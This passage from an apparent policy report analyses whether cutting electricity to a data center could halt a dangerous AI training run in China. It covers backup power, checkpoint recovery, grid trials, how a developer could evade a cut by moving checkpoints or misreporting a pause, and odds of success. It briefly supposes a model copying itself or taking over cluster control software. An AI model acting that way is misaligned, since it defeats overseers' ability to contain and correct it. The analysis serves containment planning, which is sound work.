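| Captive coal plant | Weeks, from its coal yard | Shut down the plant |
| Grid-connected wind or solar | Often not at all, otherwise while the weather allows | Order the plant to disconnect from the site |
| Off-grid wind or solar | Indefinitely, with pauses | Order the owner to shut down the plant or the servers |

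Blocking fuel is probably the most practical of these orders. Police can enforce it on the road without entering the building, and it takes effect within about a day at a site with the usual design. An operator that expected such an order could fill extra tanks beforehand, but a month's supply for 100 MW would take 60 times the usual storage, and the fire authorities would have to approve it.

Banning the use of the generators would work faster, but someone would have to make sure they stayed off. The ban would also need a separate legal basis, because the Load Management Measures encourage users to run their own generators in a shortage. Environmental rules might provide one if the site's approval allowed the generators to run only in emergencies and tests. The Emergency Response Law looks like a stronger basis if the danger is immediate.

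A private line is easiest to cut where several users share it. Inner Mongolia's rules require the renewable plants in a shared project to feed a single line into the users' substation, so opening one breaker there would stop the private supply. The other companies on the line, which might have nothing to do with AI, would lose that supply too.

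## What tests and operating logs show about training under reduced power

After a power cut, a training run can resume from its last checkpoint. Developers are used to doing this, because faults interrupt large runs every few hours even when the power stays on.

### How a run stops and resumes

Training proceeds in steps that usually take seconds. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's parameters together. Because the chips have to wait for each other, one failed machine stops the whole run and one slow machine delays the rest. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from interruptions, cites measurements in which network problems slowed 40% to 50% of large training jobs, by 15% to 35% on average.

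A checkpoint includes the model and the optimizer's records on each parameter. The optimizer is the part of the program that adjusts the parameters. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, say that a common optimizer takes up six times as much memory as the model. A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would therefore have a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes.

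After an ordinary fault, recovery goes roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software notices the fault, usually within about a minute if the machine reports an error.
2. Software or staff find the faulty machine, which takes 2 to 15 minutes.
3. A spare machine takes its place.
4. All the chips load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps they had computed since then.

After a blackout, staff don't have to search for the cause, but they do have to restart the cooling and every server and replace any machines that fail to start.

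### What a cut costs a run on 10,000 chips

An unannounced cut can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average the run loses half the interval. With enough notice to save again, it loses almost no finished work:

Time lost without notice = outage + half the checkpoint interval + restart

Time lost with notice = outage + restart

Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of the interval when checkpoints go to remote storage. They found that getting a run of about 10,000 chips going again often takes more than 10 minutes. With a 30-minute interval and a 10-minute restart, the losses are:

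| Outage | Time lost without notice | Time lost with notice | Chip-hours lost without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour 25 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 14,000 |
| 1 day | 24 hours 25 minutes | 24 hours 10 minutes | 244,000 |
| 6 days | 6 days 25 minutes | 6 days 10 minutes | 1.44 million |

Advance notice of an outage lets a site save a checkpoint, which preserves 15 minutes of work, or 2,500 chip-hours, however long the outage lasts. That is about a sixth of the loss in a one-hour outage and a negligible share in a six-day one. A site with working batteries has time to save a checkpoint even without notice, so officials would do little extra damage by cutting power without warning.

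Restarting after a blackout of the whole site would take longer than ten minutes. If it took 12 hours, a one-day power cut would delay a 90-day training run by a day and a half, which is still less than 2%.

Developers can also save training progress more often. Suppose each save stops training for *s* seconds, saves are *T* seconds apart, and a fault occurs every *M* seconds on average. Saving then takes a fraction *s*/*T* of the time, and repeating lost work takes *T*/(2*M*). The total time lost is lowest when *T* = √(2*sM*).

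In a ByteDance test on 16,384 chips, an older method stopped training for 13 seconds each time it saved a checkpoint. With a fault every 2.78 hours, the best interval between saves for that method would be about 8.5 minutes. ByteDance's own method stopped training for only 0.02 seconds per save, so it could save at every step and lose less than 1% of training efficiency.

This method helps less in a blackout than after an ordinary fault. It keeps copies in the servers' main memory, which a power cut erases, and on drives inside the same servers, which nobody can read until the power returns. To resume in another city, the developer needs a copy stored there, which may be older.

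### Interruptions in real runs

Companies have published the number of interruptions for several large runs. The figures for Meta's runs and for ByteDance's MegaScale come from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and the two later ByteDance runs from Wan and colleagues:

| Run | Chips | Period | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 | 2 weeks | over 40 |
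| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 | several weeks | over 100 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 |
| ByteDance, model with over 200 billion parameters | 9,600 | 1 month | 125 |

Meta's training run for Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware failures caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, but the run still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

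ByteDance's two later runs did useful work up to 97% of the time. At that rate, a three-month run loses about 2.7 days to routine interruptions, and a one-day blackout would add roughly a third to that lost time. Some of the interruptions were deliberate, as ByteDance's engineers stopped the two runs 51 times to change the code or data. Across all 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform, they did so 9,582 times in three months.

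The logs are strong evidence that stopping a run does not spoil it, but weaker evidence about how fast a run would recover from a blackout, because ordinary faults rarely hit many machines at once. ByteDance keeps four spares ready for a cluster of 1,024 machines and treats the loss of 32 at once as a catastrophe. Restarting all 1,024 would be a much larger recovery than any the paper describes.

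### Trials in Phoenix and London

A site whose power is reduced but not cut off can often keep training at a slower pace. Emerald AI, an American company that sells software for managing such reductions, tested this in May 2025 with Nvidia, Oracle, a local utility and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. To reduce power, the software could cap each chip's power, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips.

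The team sorted the jobs into those that could not slow down and those that could slow down by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. On two days of high demand, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within its limit. Training jobs saved a checkpoint before the software paused them.

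*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a London test in which a similar system controlled 96 newer Nvidia chips drawing 130 kW. EPRI and National Grid, the British grid company, sent the system 22 requests over five days, some without warning. In a simulated emergency, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or postponed the others.

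Both clusters met every target, but these results are weaker evidence about frontier training runs than they seem. The largest job in Phoenix used only 64 chips, so the software could slow some jobs and leave others alone. A run that fills a whole data center leaves no lower-priority jobs to slow, so its operator would have to cap every chip's power, use fewer chips or pause the run for part of the day.

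Operators can absorb small power cuts fairly well by capping the power their chips draw. In Phoenix, jobs slowed only modestly under caps close to the chips' normal limit of 400 watts, and much more under lower caps. Under mid-range caps, training a model from scratch slowed more than fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or inference. A run slowed by 25% for 30 days would fall 7.5 days behind.

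Shenzhen's 2026 plan would cut the load of users that have to run continuously by between a fifth and two fifths, about the range tested in London. Software alone could probably deliver such a cut without stopping the training run. But Emerald AI's staff wrote most of both papers, and each trial covered one small cluster rather than a whole building with its cooling. The London test lasted five days, so it does not show what weeks of reduced power would do.

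American companies have since made larger commitments, though these are contracts rather than test results. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists Google's agreements with five utilities for 1 GW of demand response from data centers.

### Chinese pilots at a larger scale

The Chinese pilots involved far more power, but their organizers have published much less about the computing. In July 2026 State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary reduced the load of a group of data centers by up to 97.8 MW within two hours. The participants included Alibaba, China Telecom's Shanghai branch and GDS Holdings. Li (2026), in *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first*, counts 16 operators, while the grid company reports 16 data centers, which would mean an average cut of about 6 MW each.

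Li compares the 97.8 MW reduction to switching off almost 140,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The power is equivalent, but that many chips did not necessarily stop. The trial combined lower power use with diesel generators and the transfer of tasks to other regions, and the published total does not show how much each contributed. If most of the reduction came from diesel, the servers hardly slowed down.

Eleven data centers in northern Hebei answered a voluntary call that August and freed slightly more power. Yicai Global quotes Ding Cong, an engineer at a Shanghai telecom design institute, who calls the response China's first coordinated adjustment of computing and the grid above 100 MW. Those 11 were a small minority of the area's centers. The grid company there now tracks the power use of 117 computing centers, according to Hebei Daily.

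In September two data centers in Wuhan, in central China, offered 15 MW through Hubei province's virtual power plant. During the October holiday, data centers in Wuhu, in Anhui, instead increased their power use, running their computers harder at midday to use surplus solar power, Shanghai Metals Market reports. The Wuhu case is arguably better evidence of control over the computing itself, because running a diesel generator can't increase a site's use of grid power.

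| Trial | Size | Change in power | Duration | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2025 | 256 chips | −25% | 3 hours | All within agreed slowdowns |
| London, reported in 2026 | 96 chips, 130 kW | −10% to −40% | 2 to 10 hours | Priority jobs near full speed, others delayed |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | 16 data centers | up to −97.8 MW | within a 2-hour window | Not reported |
| Northern Hebei, August 2026 | 11 centers | more than −100 MW | reached in about 10 minutes | Not reported |
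| Wuhan, September 2026 | 2 data centers | 15 MW on offer | not reported | Not reported |

The Chinese figures give the reductions in megawatts but not the sites' normal load, so a reduction of 100 MW across 11 centers could be a tenth of their power or most of it. These pilots therefore don't show how far a Chinese data center can reduce its load before training stops.

### How much operators are willing to adjust

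Pei Shanpeng of the State Power Investment Corporation doubts that data centers can help the grid much, because their operators want to keep expensive chips busy. He told a conference in Beijing in June 2026 that, from what his company understood, data centers "cannot really adjust power consumption load much", AsiaOne reports.

A rough calculation supports him. If a chip and its share of the server cost 200,000 yuan and last five years, each hour costs about 4.6 yuan. Idling the chip saves perhaps 1.5 kWh an hour, including cooling, which is worth about 1 yuan at the price GDS paid in 2021, so saving electricity is a poor reason to stop. But some participants in Shanghai's 2025 calls earned 6 yuan per kWh for responding fast, and at that rate an operator would earn 9 yuan an hour for each idle chip. An operator could sensibly accept that rate for a few evenings a year and still refuse to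 stop for a week.

Wang Zelin, a deputy director of State Grid's research institute in northern Hebei, is more hopeful. He told the same outlet that adjusting 15% of the load would significantly reduce the pressure to expand the grid over the next three to five years, but nobody has shown that 15% of China's computing load is adjustable. That share of the 2025 average load would have been almost 3 GW, nearly thirty times the northern Hebei call.

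Even before the AI boom, most Chinese data center operators preferred not to use power flexibly, according to interviews by Zhang Sufang of North China Electric Power University for a Chinese-German study. In Environment China's podcast *Sino-German Cooperation on Green Data Centres*, recorded after the power cuts of autumn 2021, she says they worried about reliability and had little interest in the money from demand response.

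Pei's account is compatible with the pilot results, because Pei described what operators want and the pilots show what some of them can do for a short time when they agree to it. Every trial relied on cooperative operators, who mostly chose which jobs to slow. An operator ordered to stop a valuable run could keep it going by pausing its other jobs and switching to its generators, and still report the reduction the grid company had asked for.

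In a rare account of data centers being forced to cut power, Ye Ruiqi of Greenpeace East Asia also says in the podcast that she and her colleagues had heard of data centers in Hebei "being shut down multiple times" under the rules on orderly power use. This is hearsay, without names or dates, and it is unclear whether the servers stopped or only the grid supply did. Still, it suggests that the three listed operators that kept their servers running in 2021 may have been luckier or better prepared than others.

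### Moving a run or splitting it between sites

A developer could avoid most of the delay by resuming the run elsewhere, but the trials demonstrate such a move only for inference. Williams and colleagues capped the power of 80 chips in Virginia, and the software sent about 10% of the requests to a matching cluster in Chicago. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Inference is easy to move because each request is small and both sites already have the model.

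The checkpoint of a training run is larger but can still be sent over a network. A 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about three hours to send at 10 gigabits per second, and a little over a day at 1 gigabit per second. The training data is bulkier and could go by truck if the new site had no copy. In the podcast, Ye says that Chinese companies complained of expensive bandwidth and poor connections to the west. The government has since planned better links to the western hubs, so this obstacle has probably shrunk.

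Free chips are harder to find than bandwidth. Almost no one keeps 10,000 chips idle, and only a few dozen Chinese data centers have that many. A large company could instead suspend its less important work. ByteDance has hundreds of thousands of other jobs, so it could probably free many chips for a run it cared about. The run could also continue on 5,000 chips at roughly half the speed, once engineers had divided the checkpoint differently.

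A developer that expected a power cut might spread the run over several sites from the start, but networks make this difficult. Each machine in ByteDance's clusters has eight links of 400 gigabits per second. If sites in two cities shared one link of 100 gigabits per second, exchanging two terabytes of results would take 160 seconds. A step that normally takes 20 seconds would then take 180, so the run would take nine times as long.

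A faster network or less frequent exchanges between sites can reduce this delay. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its 2023 model, across several data centers using its own very fast network. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train independently for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same link would slow the run by less than 2%, although the model may learn somewhat less from each step. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer trains its largest models this way. If one did, with 1,000 chips at each of ten sites, cutting power to one site would reduce its computing power by about a tenth, and officials would have to find and disconnect the other nine to stop the run.

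## Could a power cut serve as a halt to AI training?

Officials who tried to halt a training run by cutting off its electricity would be relying on seven premises:

1. The authorities know which site is doing the training.
2. Someone with the authority to order the cut does so.
3. The grid company can isolate the site.
4. The site's backup supply runs out, or someone switches it off.
5. The run does not continue elsewhere.
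6. The power stays off for as long as the danger lasts.
7. The harm to everyone else is tolerable.

Isolating a site is no harder for a six-month halt than for a one-week one, but six months gives the developer far more time to move the training run elsewhere and to lobby to have its power restored.

### Finding the site

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that data centers for frontier AI draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses. China has only a few dozen sites with 10,000 chips or more, and the grid companies have their addresses on file. But officials can't tell from a meter which site hosts the dangerous run. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in that exercise was to establish who was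 behind the attack. Chinese officials would more likely learn the location from the developer, a whistleblower or a foreign government than from electricity data.

If they couldn't find out, they could cut off every large site. Even at an average of 100 MW each, the 42 AI centers that China had built by the end of 2025 would draw 4.2 GW, less than the factories that Sichuan shut down in 2022. But cutting off every large site would also stop a large share of the country's AI services, so a government would need to be very alarmed to try it.

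*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Under the treaty, monitors would track electricity use to find hidden chips. Inspectors would visit any site with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters, in case someone had secretly converted one into a data center. A site with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, which draw 700 watts each, uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see, but smaller runs are harder to find.

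A power cut would work well for a frontier campus but not for the smallest run that the treaty would ban. The draft says that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations. At that rate, 1,600 of them could reach 10²⁴ in a week. They would draw 1.1 MW, or perhaps 2 MW with the rest of the servers and the cooling, which is as much as many ordinary factories use.

### Getting someone to order the cut

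The legal difficulty would probably not stop officials from cutting the power. They could stretch the Emergency Response Law, or ban the training first and then disconnect anyone who continued, as they did with cryptocurrency mining.

Local investment is a bigger obstacle. A 100 MW campus holds roughly 50,000 to 100,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost 4.6 yuan an hour, the equipment left idle by a power cut would cost 5.5 to 11 million yuan a day, or 170 to 330 million a month. City leaders who spent years attracting the campus would also worry about deterring the next investor. They would probably hear the developer's account of the danger before anyone else's, and they would have good reasons to believe it.

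On the other hand, Sichuan closed battery and semiconductor plants within a day when homes were short of power, even though those industries also had powerful political supporters. The central leadership appoints provincial leaders, so they are unlikely to refuse a clear order from Beijing. They could still delay it by asking for evidence, a written instruction or a promise of compensation, and a delay of a few days would be very useful to a developer who wants to save the training run.

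### Opening the breaker and emptying the tanks

A grid company can easily isolate a campus that has its own feeders. Isolating a few racks in a shared office building is harder, but training a frontier model takes far more hardware than that.

Texas's *S.B. No. 6* took effect on 20 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). It requires utilities to have a way to cut a new customer's load in a grid emergency before connecting that customer at transmission voltage. The rule covers customers connected after 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas users. Once the grid operator has used nearly all its other options, it can also require large sites, normally those above 75 MW, to run their backup generators or reduce their load. A separate program pays users of at least 75 MW to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. An executive of the power company NRG told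 Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power in a winter storm while nearby industry kept running. In July 2026 the state's utility commission ordered that a planned data center sharing a site with a power plant must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a breaker if necessary, Utility Dive reports. The grid operator must give the data center 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", according to the law firm White & Case. These powers apply to grid emergencies, so Texas could not use them to stop a dangerous training run while the state had electricity to spare.

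Under both the Texas rule on backup generators and the Chinese rules on shortages, a data center can comply by switching to diesel and keep all its servers running. To stop the computing, Chinese officials would also have to block fuel deliveries, and a site with tanks of the usual size would then lose power within about a day.

### Keeping the run stopped

A power cut halts training only if the run does not continue elsewhere, and that is the assumption most likely to be wrong. A developer can send a copy of its checkpoint within hours to another city, where the power cut would not affect it.

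Replacement chips are harder to find than saved copies of the model, though. If the developer moved from a campus with 50,000 to 100,000 chips to a cluster of 10,000, training would continue at 10% to 20% of its former speed, and the last 30 days of a run would take five to ten months. Officials could prevent even this, but they would have to instruct the operators of the few dozen other large data centers not to host the run, rather than cut power.

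Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment from threat neutralization. Containment stops an AI system from operating, for example by denying it computers or power. Threat neutralization then removes the system itself. If officials relax containment before neutralizing the threat, they face the same danger again. He adds that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices. A power cut can contain a training run, but neutralization requires finding and erasing or locking away every copy of the checkpoint. If the model has already copied itself to other machines, switching off the campus where it was trained will not contain it either.

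The authorities would also find a power cut harder to maintain over time. About half of Chinese cryptocurrency mining stayed off for more than six months, but few officials had a reason to defend the miners. The costlier factory stoppages of 2021 and 2022 ended much sooner.

A long cut needs a clear condition for ending it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that takes action against a dangerous AI project must publish the conditions for ending that action. A Chinese order could require the developer to hand over all copies of the checkpoint and accept inspectors before power is restored. Without a condition it can meet, the developer can only lobby for an end to the cut, and local officials losing millions of yuan a day would probably help.

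### Who else loses power

A power cut at a campus that only trains models for one company would affect hardly anyone else. Many large sites also serve cloud customers, and the harm from cutting their power is hard to predict. A hospital's generators keep its wards running, but they cannot restore an appointment system that it rents from a distant cloud company. Large banks usually have a second data center ready to take over payments, but a pharmacy chain that runs its ordering system on a single cloud site may have no backup.

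With a few hours' notice, a cloud company could move some of these customers before the power cut, but an unwilling developer could use the same time to copy its checkpoint and order diesel. The authorities would have to choose between protecting the other customers and surprising the developer, unless they had already separated the developer from those customers.

Scher and colleagues would require AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities, with as few other computers beside them as possible. This is mainly to make monitoring easier, but they also note that chips in a few places are easier to disable. A cheaper way to make chips easier to disable would be to give training halls their own feeders, so that a dispatcher could cut their power and leave the rest of the site running. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation in general makes officials more likely to authorize a shutdown, because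 they expect the damage to be manageable.

### Rough odds

The estimates below are judgements, and they apply to a dedicated 100 MW campus with full diesel backup. They assume that Beijing has judged a training run there dangerous and that the developer has refused to stop it. Each figure also assumes that the premises above it hold, so multiplying the figures in a column gives the overall chance.

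| Premise | Run halted for a week | Run halted for six months |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities know the site | 90% | 90% |
| Someone orders a power cut within days | 70% | 70% |
| The grid company isolates the site | 97% | 97% |
| Backup ends within two days | 90% | 90% |
| The run does not continue elsewhere | 80% | 25% |
| The power stays off | 90% | 40% |
| The harm to others is tolerable | 95% | 85% |
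| All seven | about 38% | about 5% |

For a one-week halt, the weakest premise is that the government would order a power cut, largely because a government determined enough to do so might well send police into the building instead. For a six-month halt, the most useful thing officials could do is warn other data centers not to take the training run. If that raised the chance that none would take it from 25% to 70%, the overall chance of a six-month halt would rise to about 13%. The main remaining difficulty would be keeping a very expensive campus without power for half a year.

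### A 100 MW campus from order to restart

The following timeline is hypothetical. A 100 MW training campus in a western hub has two dedicated feeders, enough generators to power the whole site and 12 hours of fuel. The developer has a 14-terabyte checkpoint and a 10-gigabit-per-second link to another city. In both cases, Beijing tells the province at 09:00 on Monday to stop the run.

| Time | Cooperative operator and local government | Reluctant operator and local government |
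|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The developer saves a checkpoint and pauses the run | City leaders ask for proof; the developer starts copying its checkpoint |
| Monday 13:00 | Staff finish shutting down the servers | The copy arrives in the other city |
| Monday 15:00 | The operator locks the generators off and the grid company opens the breakers | Training continues |
| Thursday 10:00 | The site is dark | The grid company opens the breakers; generators start, and training continues at half speed to save fuel |
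| Friday 10:00 | The site is dark | Police have turned back the tankers, the tanks are empty and the site goes dark |
| Sunday | The site is dark | The developer resumes the run on 10,000 chips in another province |
| Second Monday 15:00 | Inspectors are satisfied and power returns | The run continues slowly elsewhere |
| Second Tuesday 03:00 | Training resumes after a 12-hour restart | The run continues slowly elsewhere |
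| Third Friday | Training continues | The city persuades the province to restore power, and training resumes at full speed 12 hours later |

With cooperation, the site has no power six hours after Beijing's instruction, and the training run loses just under eight days. Training stops five hours before the power is cut, so the cut only adds some assurance that nobody will quietly restart it.

The reluctant operator's site takes 97 hours to shut down and then stays off for two weeks. The developer loses about 13 days of progress, because the slow run elsewhere makes up only a day or two. That seriously delays a 90-day run but does not end it. The four hours after Beijing's instruction matter more than the three days of argument that follow, because the developer transfers the checkpoint off the site in those four hours. If the province had disconnected the network at 10:00 on Monday, the developer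 would have needed someone to carry out the drives.

### Narrower orders

A direct instruction to stop the job is the obvious first choice. Engineers can pause a run in minutes, and the site's other customers keep their service. Chinese regulators have instructed AI companies directly before, telling them to cancel orders for Nvidia chips. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would also let an international technical body order a pause if a run showed worrying capabilities or behavior, and would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²² operations in person. Without inspectors, the authorities depend on the operator's honesty. A company could pause one job, start another under a different name and report that it had complied.

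Disconnecting a data center from the network would keep the checkpoint in the building and stop the model from reaching outside computers, but it would not stop a training run that has its data on site. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly, partly because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and many private links. Disconnecting one campus is far easier because a few telecom operators own its connections. Cloud customers at the site would lose their service, as they would in a power cut, but their data and machines would be ready when the connection returned.

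Seizure is the most thorough option. Police who took over the building would control the generators, the servers and the drives. Guarding the doors and taking custody of the storage would be enough, so they would not need to remove the 6,000 to 12,500 servers that a 100 MW campus might contain. Seizure takes more people than opening a breaker, and some of them would have to understand the equipment. Copies of the data in other cities would still be out of reach until someone found them.

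A power cut adds most to an instruction to pause when the operator won't obey or the authorities can't be sure it has complied. Grid company staff can cut the supply from their own substation, without entering the building or needing the operator's cooperation. The authorities can also check that the meter reads zero and the generators are locked much more easily than they can check a company's claim to have paused one job among thousands. The threat alone may help, since an operator who expects to lose power within the hour has a strong reason to comply.

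Opening a breaker is probably most useful when the control software itself is suspect. If a model in training had gained access to the programs that manage the cluster, staff could not rely on the pause command or on a screen reporting that the job had stopped, but a worker could still open a breaker by hand. Even then, it would make sense to disconnect the network first.

In an ordinary dispute with a large Chinese company, the sensible order is to instruct the company to stop training, then send inspectors, then cut its network connection, and cut its power only if it still refuses. In an emergency, the authorities might cut the network and power together and accept the harm to other customers.

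### Electricity in plans for an AI emergency

Vermeer does not assess power cuts to data centers because he is looking for options with global reach against an AI that has spread around the world. He writes that the authorities might cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region if they could identify specific targets. He assesses three global options: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and using specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. He finds none of them reliable. Exposing even a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse might take about 150 detonations.

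A power cut is therefore a mild option by Vermeer's standards, but Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power infrastructure in the most severe of his three classes of response. He puts denying an AI system access to computers one class lower, along with network shutdowns. He warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Vermeer and Gruetzemacher differ mostly over scale. Opening the breakers at one campus is a much smaller step than blacking out a country, and it fits better in Gruetzemacher's class for denying access to computers. He also recommends that energy infrastructure have physical rapid-shutdown controls in human hands, which would help with a power cut at either scale.

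In the draft by Scher and colleagues, electricity is mainly used to find chips, and cheap power is one possible reward for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. The draft's article on last-resort measures lists sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, military strikes and "physical disablement" of facilities. It does not name power cuts, although "physical disablement" would cover them. Scher and colleagues also suggest a more selective option. American and Chinese officials could install switches inside each other's chip clusters and use them to shut the clusters off permanently if either country left the agreement.

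A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector*, argues against reducing the subject to "cut the power". It lists emergency curtailment and mandatory shutdown mechanisms among other measures, including safety conditions that a data center would have to meet before connecting to the grid. Those conditions look more promising for China than an emergency cut, because Chinese officials already decide which data centers get energy and can ask for commitments before anyone buys the chips.

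China's policy has moved towards preventing a loss of control over AI but has not settled how to stop a training run. The country's most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpret it as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. China Daily (2025) reports that the new version adds a principle on preventing loss of control, and quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap". The framework gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

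Recommendations like these are for the people who build and run AI systems. A standards body cannot give orders to a grid company, so the authority to disconnect a data center would have to come from a law or a government order. The national emergency plan would be a natural place for the procedure, since it already covers who takes command in a crisis.
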